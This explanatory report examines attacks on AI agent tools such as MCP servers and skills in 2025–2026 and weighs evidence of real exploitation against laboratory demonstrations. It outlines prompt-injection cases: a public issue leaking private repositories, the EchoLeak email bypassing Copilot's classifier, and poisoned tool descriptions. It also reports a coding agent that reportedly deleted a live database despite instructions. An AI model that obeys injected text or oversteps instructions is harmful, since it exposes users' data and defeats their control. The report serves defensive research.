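# Attacks on AI agent tools: what attackers have done and what researchers have only demonstrated, 2025 to 2026

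## How agent tools work and how they can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The model itself only produces text, so other software carries out actions such as opening a file, looking up a customer or sending a message. Each action available to the model is a tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program that offers tools over MCP is called an MCP server.

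Before MCP, developers mostly wired each application to each service by hand. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, express the cost as a product: M applications and N tools needed up to M × N separate connections. Ten assistants and twenty services could need 200 pieces of custom code, where a shared protocol needs one adapter for each, or 30. Servers multiplied quickly once they were this cheap to connect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, put the number publicly available by August 2025 at more than 16,000, the vast majority of them the work of community developers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits have passed 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. (Automated builds fetch the same kit over and over, so this is not a count of users.)

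### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer has a coding assistant on her laptop and types, "Read issue 12 and email Tom a summary." An issue is an entry in a software project's list of bugs and requests, and on a public project almost anyone can write one. She has connected the assistant to two MCP servers, one for issues and one for email. The company that hosts her code runs the issue server on its own machines. The email server is a small program she downloaded to the laptop.

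In the documentation of the Model Context Protocol, the assistant is the host. For each server the host creates a client, a component that maintains the connection to that server and no other. The request then goes like this:

1. The host asks both servers which tools they have. Each server returns a list with a name, a description in ordinary language and the expected inputs for every tool. The host merges the lists and sends them to the model together with the developer's request.
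2. The model, which in this case runs in its provider's data centre, replies with a tool call: the name of the issue-reading tool and the number 12. It has no connection of its own to the issue server.
3. The host intercepts the call, perhaps asks the developer to approve it, and forwards it to the issue server with an access token, a string of characters that proves she granted access. The server checks the token and returns the text of the issue.
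4. The host adds that text to the conversation and sends it to the model, which writes a summary and replies with a second call, this time to the email tool, with Tom's address and the message.
5. The host passes the call to the email server on the laptop. That program logs in to the developer's mail account with a password from its settings and sends the message.
6. The confirmation goes back to the model, and the model tells the developer that it has finished.

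The issue server cannot access her laptop, but it can do whatever her token permits on the hosting company's systems. The email server holds only a mail password, but it runs as an ordinary program under her account, so unless she has restricted its access, it can also read her documents and any other passwords she keeps in files.

The Model Context Protocol is designed to keep the full conversation with the host and isolate the servers from one another, so neither server receives the whole exchange. However, everything goes into the model's context, the text it works from. At step 4, that context contains both the developer's instructions and a stranger's words from the issue, and the model's next output is a call to a different server. Isolating the two servers does not prevent the stranger's words from influencing that call.

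Any check has to come from the host. The trade publication TechInformed reports in *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* that, according to MCP's specification, the protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety, and the people who build hosts, clients and servers are responsible for both. Hosts offer approval prompts, but these have gaps. Microsoft's guide for its code editor, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, warns that even the manual setting does not prompt for every action, because rules and saved approvals can let calls through. A user who approves fetching a web page with the built-in Copilot tool gets no separate chance to look at the page before the model uses it.

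### Where the different tools run

A local MCP server, like the email program above, runs on the same machine as the host. Users can often install one just by copying a block of configuration from the server's web page into the host's settings. At the next launch, the host downloads the program and starts it. Zhao and colleagues describe the common design as "configure once, run always", because the host then starts the server at every launch without asking again. Some configuration blocks also tell the host to fetch the newest version each time. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises host developers to warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, and to run these servers in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network.

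A remote server runs on its operator's machines and typically serves many clients. The user adds only the server's address, so no new code reaches her laptop. The operator receives whatever the agent puts into a call and can change how the server behaves at any time without the user installing anything.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) later introduced skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when a task calls for them. The central file is plain text. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and description. If the model judges a skill relevant, it loads the full instructions, then any other files they refer to. Anthropic's example skill teaches the model to fill in PDF forms and includes a short program that extracts the form fields.

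The script in a skill runs wherever the agent runs its commands. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent, unless the user turns on its newer isolation modes. An MCP tool has typed inputs that the model fills in, whereas a skill consists of directions for the model to follow, so no boundary separates the skill's content from its commands. A skill can also arrive inside someone else's project without the user choosing it. The maintainers of the format therefore suggest, in Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, that agents load such skills only after the user has marked the project folder as trusted.

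Editor extensions, which are older than agents, are add-ons to code editors and run whether or not a model calls them. Microsoft explains in Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* that an extension has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. Some extensions now contain an agent. GitLab states in *Security considerations for editor extensions* that its extensions can run agents on a developer's workstation without a container to isolate them from the rest of the machine.

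An AI gateway is a server that routes requests from many users to several model providers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that organisations can host themselves, covers more than 100 providers through one interface and can also connect to MCP servers. The organisation stores its provider keys, the secrets that let it use and pay for each model, in the gateway. Employees and applications get what LiteLLM's *What Is an AI Gateway?* calls virtual keys, which can have narrower permissions and provide access without exposing the provider keys. Losing a virtual key is therefore less serious than losing a provider key, but a break-in at the gateway is more serious than either because it can expose all the provider keys.

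### Four routes of attack

The simplest way to attack an agent tool is to exploit a conventional flaw in a server that the attacker can reach. For example, if an MCP server is meant to share files from one folder but fails to check the file names in requests, a stranger on the network could use it to read files in another folder. This attack doesn't require a language model, and the remedies are old. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), still lists authentication, authorization and input checking as necessary protections, but adds that agents bring risks that established defences do not adequately address.

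*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites an analysis by Hasan and colleagues that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. A flaw in published code may never be exploited, and security researchers speak of exploitation "in the wild" only once an attacker has used a flaw against a system without its owner's consent. Anyone who finds a gateway or remote server on the public internet can reach it, whereas a local server that exchanges messages only with its host is much harder to reach.

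Attackers can also get in through the software that people install. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker publishes a malicious package, or takes over one that users already trust, and waits for people to install or update it. Machines set to update automatically can install the malicious version without any mistake by their owners. An attacker can also publish a harmless server and change it after it gains users, which practitioners call a rug pull. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes two ways to take over someone else's server: using leaked credentials for its code repository, or reclaiming a deleted or redirected link that a public registry still lists. Publishing is easy because, as Li and colleagues point out, neither MCP nor the major community marketplaces for skills require a security review. OpenAI did require one for ChatGPT plugins,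 an earlier mechanism that it shut down in 2024.

In prompt injection, the attacker places text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The attack needs no software flaw and no installation. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. In the request above, a prankster could add to issue 12 an instruction that all summaries must rhyme, and Tom might receive a rhyming summary.

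*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data. It says current defences, which include detecting suspicious text and training models to prioritise real instructions, try to add that distinction. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Here, the prankster has to go through the agent, which is authorised to send mail from the developer's account.

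Prompt injection can also arrive by the supply-chain route. An attacker can hide instructions in a skill or in a tool's description, which the host passes to the model at step 1. A package can therefore be malicious even if all of its code is clean.

Finally, an attacker may steal a key or token without attacking the agent at all. Anyone who holds it has the access it grants. If a teacher posted a screenshot of her assistant's settings with a calendar token visible, a reader could use the token to view her calendar. How much a thief can do depends on how broad the permissions are. The MCP guidance describes a token that covers all files, all databases and administration because the client requested every permission at the start. A thief can use such a token on systems unrelated to the task, and revoking it interrupts all the work that relies on it.

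Real attacks can combine these routes. An attacker can use a stolen token to publish a malicious update, which can then collect more tokens from the machines that install it. Counts of attacks by route therefore depend on whether analysts classify such a case by how the attacker got in or by what the attacker took.

### Attacks on agents, attacks with agents, and accidents

In all four routes, the attacker reaches somebody else's agent, or the tools and keys it uses. News reports often group these attacks with crimes committed using agents and with damage that involves no attacker. A thief who directs his own agent to probe a shop's website is attacking the shop, and there may be nothing wrong with the agent's tools. An example of damage without an attacker appears in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which cites a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly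 deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. There was no intruder to find or malicious package to withdraw, though tighter permissions might have limited the loss, as they might limit an attack.

The three are often counted together. Kumar and colleagues' registry holds 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026, and its categories include conventional vulnerabilities, malicious components, prompt injection, misuse and actions with no adversary. In 92 of the records, nearly a fifth, no adversary triggered the failure, so the total is not a count of attacks. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, label each record so readers can separate these cases, and they warn against treating them all as undifferentiated "incidents".

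It is hard to know which of the four routes attackers have used against agents' tools, and how often, because the routes leave different traces. An attempt on a flawed server may show up in its logs, and a malicious package leaves copies that investigators can examine. A successful prompt injection can be hard to recognise, because the result may be an email that the user's agent sent from the user's own account. A thief with a valid token also looks much like its owner, and according to the MCP guidance, when a server merely passes tokens along, the logs of the service behind it may show the wrong source for a request. Public reports are also biased. Kumar and colleagues observe that their counts reflect who publishes, and that people seldom report defences that worked.

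## What counts as evidence of exploitation

Two organisations can agree on all the facts about a flaw and still disagree about whether attackers have exploited it, because they set different standards of proof. This matters especially for agent tools, because many published flaws have a working demonstration but few have a known victim.

### Two kinds of list and a forecast

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Civilian federal agencies must fix the flaws on it by set deadlines. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry:

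- The flaw has a CVE identifier, a public number for one disclosed software flaw.
- Reliable evidence shows that someone has actively exploited it in the wild, meaning that an actor executed malicious code on a system without its owner's permission.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation. A flaw can qualify even if the attacker's target was not vulnerable, or was a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to record attacks. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw) do not count. CISA accepts that publishing a proof of concept can make attacks more likely, but does not treat publication as evidence that one has happened. An entry in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog therefore shows that someone attempted an attack, but there may have been no victim.

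CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalog, is worded more narrowly and refers to a threat actor using the exploit against public or private organisations. In practice, CISA seems to follow the broader rule. SecurityWeek reports that CISA buys threat-intelligence feeds that include honeypot detections and adds flaws on that basis if it finds the information reliable.

Attackers may have exploited a flaw even if it is not in the catalog. Jericho (2024), in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts*, argues that CISA's standard of proof takes time to meet, so the catalog lags behind mass exploitation of some flaws. The catalog also lists only flaws with CVE identifiers, so it can omit token theft and prompt injection attacks that involve no such flaw, however many people they harm.

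VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability intelligence, has a looser rule. Under its *Coverage Criteria*, a flaw qualifies if anyone has publicly reported it as exploited in the wild or if the company's own detection network has caught an attempt. The flaw doesn't need a patch, and if it has no CVE identifier, VulnCheck can assign one. In May 2025 VulnCheck described its list as 173% larger than CISA's and 27 days faster on average. But an entry may be no more reliable than the public report behind it, so readers need to check that report.

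The number of vulnerabilities listed as exploited varies widely with each catalogue's rules and sources. In 2026 *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a collection kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), showed 1,713 entries for CISA. The vulnerability database GCVE showed 62 for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and 1,307 for the Shadowserver Foundation, which relies on a worldwide network of honeypots. None of these totals is an estimate of how many flaws attackers have used.

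The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), often quoted beside these lists, is a forecast. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, quotes a definition of EPSS as the probability of observing any exploitation attempt against a flaw in the next 30 days. If the model is well calibrated, about five in every hundred flaws with a score of 5% will have a detected attempt in that time.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was trained. Four organisations supplied detections from intrusion sensors and honeypots between July 2016 and December 2022. These covered 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published. The model was trained to predict such detections from 1,477 inputs, including published exploit code, the number of references in a flaw's record, and mentions on Twitter.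 Publicity can therefore raise a flaw's score before anyone has attacked it.

The detections have limits too. Sensors detect only the attacks they are programmed to detect, and most face the public internet, so they are poor at detecting attacks that begin inside a user's machine. Jacobs and colleagues could not separate attackers from researchers and companies testing exploits, although they believed such testing was only a small part of the activity. They also found little overlap between the strict and sensor-based approaches. In December 2022 the sensors recorded activity against almost 8,000 flaws, and the KEV catalog contained only 5.9% of them.

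*EPSS and CISA KEV*, from Risk Based Prioritization, quotes advice from FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams that hosts the EPSS project, that evidence of exploitation should override an EPSS score. Even a score of 99% does not show that an attack has happened.

### A scale of evidence

Reports about agent tools draw on at least seven kinds of evidence. The table shows what each kind establishes about intent (whether someone meant to attack an unwilling party), reach (which systems the attack could or did get to) and harm, and how people commonly misread it.

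| Evidence | Intent | Reach | Harm | Common mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw shown in a laboratory | None; the researchers control the target | Versions and settings like those in the test | Possible only | Reading a demonstration as an attack |
| Scanning for the product | Interest, with purpose unknown | Systems visible to the scanner | None | Counting researchers' scanners as attackers |
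| Valid protocol handshake | Interest in this protocol, with purpose unknown | Servers that answer strangers | None from the handshake itself | Counting surveys, directories and monitoring tools as attackers |
| Exploit fired at a decoy | Usually hostile | Real systems exposed in the same way | None; the decoy holds nothing real | Counting decoys as victims, or researchers' tests as attacks |
| Malicious software published for victims to find | Hostile, if the code's purpose is clear | Anyone who might install it | None until someone runs it | Treating downloads as victims, or a researcher's test package as a crime |
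| Execution on a real user's machine | Hostile, if the user did not agree to it | At least one real system | Unauthorised access; further loss unknown | Mistaking an analyst's test machine for a user's |
| Named victim or measured loss | Depends on the cause | At least that victim | Established | Treating an estimate as a loss, or an accident as an attack |

A handshake is the opening exchange in which two programs establish that they use the same protocol. Someone who sends a web server a generic request may not know what is running there, but someone who opens with correctly formed MCP messages is almost certainly looking for MCP servers. The messages don't reveal the sender's intent, because a researcher counting servers would send the same ones as an attacker.

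Automated builds, security scanners, and mirrors that keep copies of whole registries all inflate download counts. Honeypots, which are decoy servers, can similarly inflate server counts. A survey of exposed servers may include honeypots that other researchers set up, and an attacker who boasts of 200 compromised servers may be counting some honeypots among them.

The rows run roughly from weak evidence to strong, but not in a strict order. A malicious package with no installations is clearer evidence of intent than an old exploit that a bot sends to every address on the internet, but the bot may reach more real machines. A firm may have a measured loss without an attacker, as in the reported database deletion on Replit. Attackers also skip rows, since someone who poisons an update doesn't need to scan for a server or send an exploit. A lack of activity on decoys is therefore not evidence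 of whether attackers are using that route.

### What a null result is worth

Suppose researchers put out *n* decoys, watch them for a month and record no attack. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker hits any one decoy in a month, the same for each and independent of the others. The chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

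(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the researchers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of 100 decoys is attacked, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 decoys, again with no attacks.

The exact formula is better when there are few decoys. Carter and Woolson (2004) derived it in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, and they warned against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. For ten decoys that record no attacks, the formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the attack rate.

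The security company GreyNoise deployed MCP honeypots in three configurations and saw no exploitation attempt specific to MCP. If we count them as three trials, the bound is 63%, so attackers could have been targeting well over half of all such servers during that period without this result being very surprising. Three is a generous count because the configurations differed. One server was open to anyone, one required a key, and one simulated a developer's machine with a deliberately exposed key. Taken separately, each configuration had one trial, for which the bound is 95%. GreyNoise concluded that MCP servers were "being noticed, but not pursued". That fairly describes what happened to its decoys, but it is weak evidence of how often attackers target other people's servers.

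More decoys would help only if they were independent. If all 300 sat with one hosting company and attackers had learned to skip that company's addresses, the researchers would learn little more from them than from a single decoy. The bound also applies only to the period they watched and the kind of attack the decoys could record. Even a rate of 1% a month would mean about 100 victims a month among 10,000 similar servers.

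When a study finds no adverse effects, the medical methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both checks also apply when no company has reported an attack on its agents. In an example from *Missing data as data*, a survey that finds no burglaries means much more if 99% of a city's residents answered it than if 10% did. The *n* in the formula has to be the number of organisations that would have noticed an attack and reported it. Nobody knows that number, but it is surely far below the number that use agents.

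### The mcp-remote flaw and its disputed label

CVE-2025-6514 is one of the best-known flaws in an agent tool. JFrog, a software company that also sells security products, disclosed it on 9 July 2025. It affects mcp-remote, a small program that runs on the user's machine and relays messages between a remote MCP server and a host that can connect only to local ones.

When a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page and mcp-remote opens that address in a browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) shows that affected versions passed the address to the operating system without checking that it was safe. On Windows, a malicious server could send an address that made the machine run the attacker's commands. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw, which received a severity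 score of 9.6 out of 10.

The attacker has to wait for the victim to connect. Either the victim adds a malicious or hijacked server, or someone on the same local network tampers with an unencrypted connection. Scanning the internet for exposed servers would not find vulnerable users.

JFrog demonstrated the flaw by opening the calculator on a Windows machine and then writing a file to its disk. It called this the first full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario". In context, the phrase refers to a realistic set-up, though readers could easily take it to mean an attack. JFrog mentions no attacker or victim in its disclosure, so on the scale above this is a flaw shown in a laboratory.

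Thirteen months later Aviatrix, a company that sells cloud network security, published a threat page that lists the flaw as "exploited in the wild". The page describes an attack that starts with mcp-remote, uses stolen passwords to spread through a company and ends in ransomware. It estimates seven days of downtime and a loss of $500,000. But it names no victim, attacker or date of attack, and it gives no technical evidence that another analyst could check. The account reads as a hypothetical case, and it matches each stage with an Aviatrix product or control. It also gets basic facts wrong. It attributes mcp-remote to Anthropic, although JFrog names an independent developer, Glen Maddern, as the main maintainer, and it dates the discovery of the flaw to August 2026.

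Aviatrix cites a news article about how MCP servers can expose company secrets, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, and a page from the security company Strobes. The database entry repeats JFrog's description of the flaw. Strobes' *CVE-2025-6514* states that exploits are available and that exploitation within 30 days is very likely. The first claim is about code and the second is an EPSS forecast, so neither shows that an attack has happened. Around the same time, an Aviatrix account wrote that its analysis "reveals attackers exploiting" the flaw, according to the social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025). Aviatrix may have private data to support that claim, but its threat page includes none.

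CISA's records do not support the label either. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a copy of the OpenCVE database, marks the flaw as absent from the KEV catalog. The flaw has a CVE identifier and a fix, so the listing requirement it has not met is reliable evidence of exploitation. CISA also attached an assessment of "Exploitation: none" to the official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025). That assessment is weak evidence because CISA made it 24 minutes after the record went public. GCVE's copy (2025) still showed the same entry in November 2026, but nobody had updated the assessment, so it is not evidence about the months since.

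The exploits that Strobes mentions have little substance. In mid-2026 EIP's *CVE-2025-6514* listed three public exploits. EIP's automated analysis describes one as a scanner without exploit code and another as a to-do list. The third is labelled "working" but described as an ordinary proxy that connects MCP clients to remote servers, which is what mcp-remote itself does. A capable attacker would not need any of them, because JFrog published its method in detail. Intruder also records a post from August 2025 offering to sell an exploit. The post suggests that somebody thought an exploit would sell, but it doesn't show that anyone bought it or was attacked with it.

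The EPSS score for CVE-2025-6514 was 0.28% in 2025, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-6514 mcp-remote* (2025). On 15 June 2026 it jumped overnight from 12% to 47%, which CVELogic's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) interpreted as "growing attacker interest". A change in the scoring model is a more likely explanation, because Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the same date for the release of a new version with a different calibration method and a better classifier for exploit code. By 5 November the score had reached 77%, according to GCVE. The June version change does not by itself account for this later rise, which could reflect new detections, new code or just more discussion, and the score alone does not show which.

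The most widely repeated claim about victims seems to come from a download count. In the posts that Intruder collected, mcp-remote had 437,000 downloads on 10 July 2025, the day after the flaw was disclosed. By 11 July, one user wrote that 437,000 systems were at risk. On 14 August, JFrog's account announced that the flaw "has compromised 437K+ AI dev environments", which goes far beyond the company's disclosure. The claim was still circulating in May 2026, by then with a list of what the attackers had supposedly taken. Docker, which sells a product for running MCP servers more safely, also features the flaw in its series *MCP Horror Stories*. Docker introduces the series as documented cases of exploitation "against actual organizations and developers", but its account of this flaw starts with JFrog's discovery rather than an attack.

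So the label rests on Aviatrix's assertion, and the only evidence others can check comes from JFrog's laboratory. Someone may still have exploited the flaw without being noticed. Decoy MCP servers like GreyNoise's could not have detected this, because the vulnerable program is the client, which makes the connection. To catch such an attack, researchers would need decoy clients that connect to many unfamiliar servers, or logs from users' machines that show mcp-remote starting a program it had no reason to start.

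## What researchers have demonstrated, and under what conditions

JFrog attacked its own machine when it opened the calculator through mcp-remote, and most demonstrations are likewise run on the researchers' own systems. They prove that an attack can work, but a reader also needs to know what conditions the researchers set up and how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

### Private data leaked through a public issue

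In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed how a stranger could get at private projects through GitHub's official MCP server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has a public and a private repository (project folder) on GitHub and has connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant. The attacker controls only the text of an issue on the public repository. When the user asks the assistant to look at the open issues, it reads the attacker's instructions, fetches data from the private repository, and publishes the data in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one.

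Invariant Labs ran the attack on its own demonstration account with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The pull request exposed the name of a private project, the account holder's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The same leak can happen to other users only if their agent can access private repositories as well as a public one, and they approve its tool calls. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers who check each action can avoid the leak, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow".

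heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack uses no bug in the server. Invariant Labs agrees, and concludes that GitHub cannot solve the problem with a patch of its own. It recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and also recommends its own security products. It mentions no real victim. It does write of discovering the attack path "in the wild", but it evidently means that its scanner found the path in a real product, not that an attacker had used it.

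### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and documents. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security published an attack, EchoLeak, in which the attacker only had to send the employee an email. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the email got past Microsoft's link redaction and its classifier for injected instructions. The attacker could then extract data without logging in to anything.

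The attack became known as "zero-click", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as not relying on specific user behaviour. This is nearly right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the user, who never had to click on the email, did have to ask Copilot something before it retrieved the email. Someone who uses Copilot every day would easily meet this condition.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, before the researchers published. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that customers had nothing to install and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft made the stronger claim that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.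 Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it can judge this better than the maker of a program that people download could. But the flaw was in Microsoft's own product, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody has documented harm to a customer. SecurityWeek's headline, *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, could easily suggest that thieves had used the method, but the article says only that they could have. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle.

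### Chained flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic maintains an MCP server that lets agents operate Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in that server. It accepted requests for folders other than the one the user had configured, it would turn any folder into a Git repository, and it passed the model's input to Git unchecked, so an attacker could overwrite files.

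The attacker starts with a prompt injection, for example in a project's README file or on a web page. If the agent had only the Git server, an attacker could destroy files or load private ones into the model's context, but Cyata found no direct way to send them out. To run their own code, the attacker also needed the agent to have a tool that could write files, because the attack relied on a Git setting that runs a command whenever Git processes certain files. Cyata says most set-ups had such a tool, either Anthropic's filesystem server or one built into the code editor. Its claim that the flaws "work on any configuration out of the box" is true only of destroying files and loading private ones into the context.

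The Hacker News (2026) scores the severity of the file-overwriting flaw at 8.1 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 6.4 under version 4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores it at 6.3 under version 4, which it rates as medium.

Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited them. This is less reassuring than Microsoft's assurance about Copilot, because the Git server runs on users' own machines and Anthropic has no central log that would show an attack.

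### Poisoned tool descriptions

In a larger experiment, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*) assumed that the user had already installed a malicious MCP server alongside a legitimate one. The malicious server hid instructions in its tool descriptions. The user then made a harmless request. The researchers had planted a secret in the agent's working folder, and they checked whether it reached a server they had set up to receive it.

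The researchers combined 45 attacks with 18 models and 12 set-ups, mostly frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. Of the 9,215 tests that gave a result, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. The secret reached the receiving server in only 255 of them (2.8% of the 9,215). In another 487, the agent contacted that server but did not deliver the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a call or read a file as the attacker wanted, but no traffic confirmed a theft. Of those calls, 1,067 went to dummy tools that forwarded nothing, so 2.8% probably understates how often a real attacker would have received data.

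The choice of model affected attack success rates far more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of tests with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and in 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Within Anthropic's Sonnet line, the rate fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, so an attack demonstrated on last year's model may not work on this year's. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

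Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about the problem to four organisations, which rejected them all. They see this as a sign that no one is taking responsibility. One objection to their threat model is that the malicious servers in the experiment ran on the victim's own machine, so they could have read the secret and sent it off with a few lines of ordinary code, without persuading a model to do anything. Poisoned descriptions are more useful to an attacker who runs a remote server and has no code on the victim's machine, or who wants to get past a scanner that inspects only code.

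### Searching for weak servers at scale

Other researchers look for weaknesses across many servers at once. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with 28,715 addresses from search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a password or key.

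An open server can be attacked only if somebody finds it and decides to use it, and an attack will do little harm unless the server holds or controls something valuable. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers. They reported it to the company, and they do not say that anyone else had found it. The 40.55% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations are at risk, although some of the organisations it includes could be seriously harmed.

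Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Every server had at least one flaw. The researchers found 325 flaws in total, nine of which received CVE identifiers. They had started with 1,118 candidates and removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the sample probably leaves out the best-protected servers. Many of the flaws can be exploited only if the attacker lures a user into opening a prepared link.

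Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, sent test attacks to live servers. Over four rounds in July 2026 he confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, which led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. Nineteen were public when he wrote, and the other 49 were confidential to give maintainers time to fix them. In one case, a search tool returned far more data when he added a fragment of database code to his query. In another, he concluded that a server could reach its cloud provider's internal credentials service, because a request to that service took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. He retrieved no credentials, and the delay could also mean that the request had hung.

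Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. He calls these servers "unauthenticated" in his discussion, but many of them used fixed tokens or API keys instead. In the one round where he counted servers that required no credentials, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%. His sample is biased in the same direction as Zhou and colleagues', because he could not test servers that rejected his first messages. He worked alone, and nobody else checked his findings.

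Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Attackers have little time to reach a server that exists for only an afternoon, and a server's disappearance does not mean that its owner fixed anything.

The October 2026 headlines about 253 flaws in 118 servers came from a test on the researchers' own computers. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) ran 273 open-source MCP servers and fuzzed their tools, meaning they fed them large numbers of hostile inputs. Their software flagged 508 possible bugs, and the researchers confirmed 253 of them by hand. In 115 of these, a tool repeated hostile text in its output without making it safe, and in 58, an attacker could write misleading entries into a log. Another 64 were more serious because they allowed access to files outside the permitted folder, and three let an attacker run system commands.

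Ananto and colleagues deliberately did not address how an attacker would get a hostile input to the tool. They argue that tools should never trust what a model sends them. To support this, they gave a model text in the format of a tool call and asked it to repeat the text. All six agent frameworks they tried treated the repeated text as a real call. The 253 bugs are therefore worth fixing, but they don't amount to 253 attacks, as Divya (2026) also notes near the end of the news report *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*.

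How many flaws researchers count depends heavily on what they accept as a flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 24 validated flaws in MCP software that were publicly disclosed up to February 2026.

### Would users install a malicious server?

Shaikh and Montaruli started with a malicious server already in place, and Zhao and colleagues assumed in their experiments that users would follow the attacker's installation instructions. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with an imitation marketplace of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious. They recruited 20 people through universities, research institutes and personal referrals. Most were researchers, developers or students, and 18 had some familiarity with MCP.

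The participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without knowing that any were malicious. They picked 3.15 on average, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. This sounds alarming, but it is close to what chance would produce. There are 286 ways to choose three servers out of 13, and 84 of them avoid all four malicious ones:

1 − 84/286 ≈ 0.71

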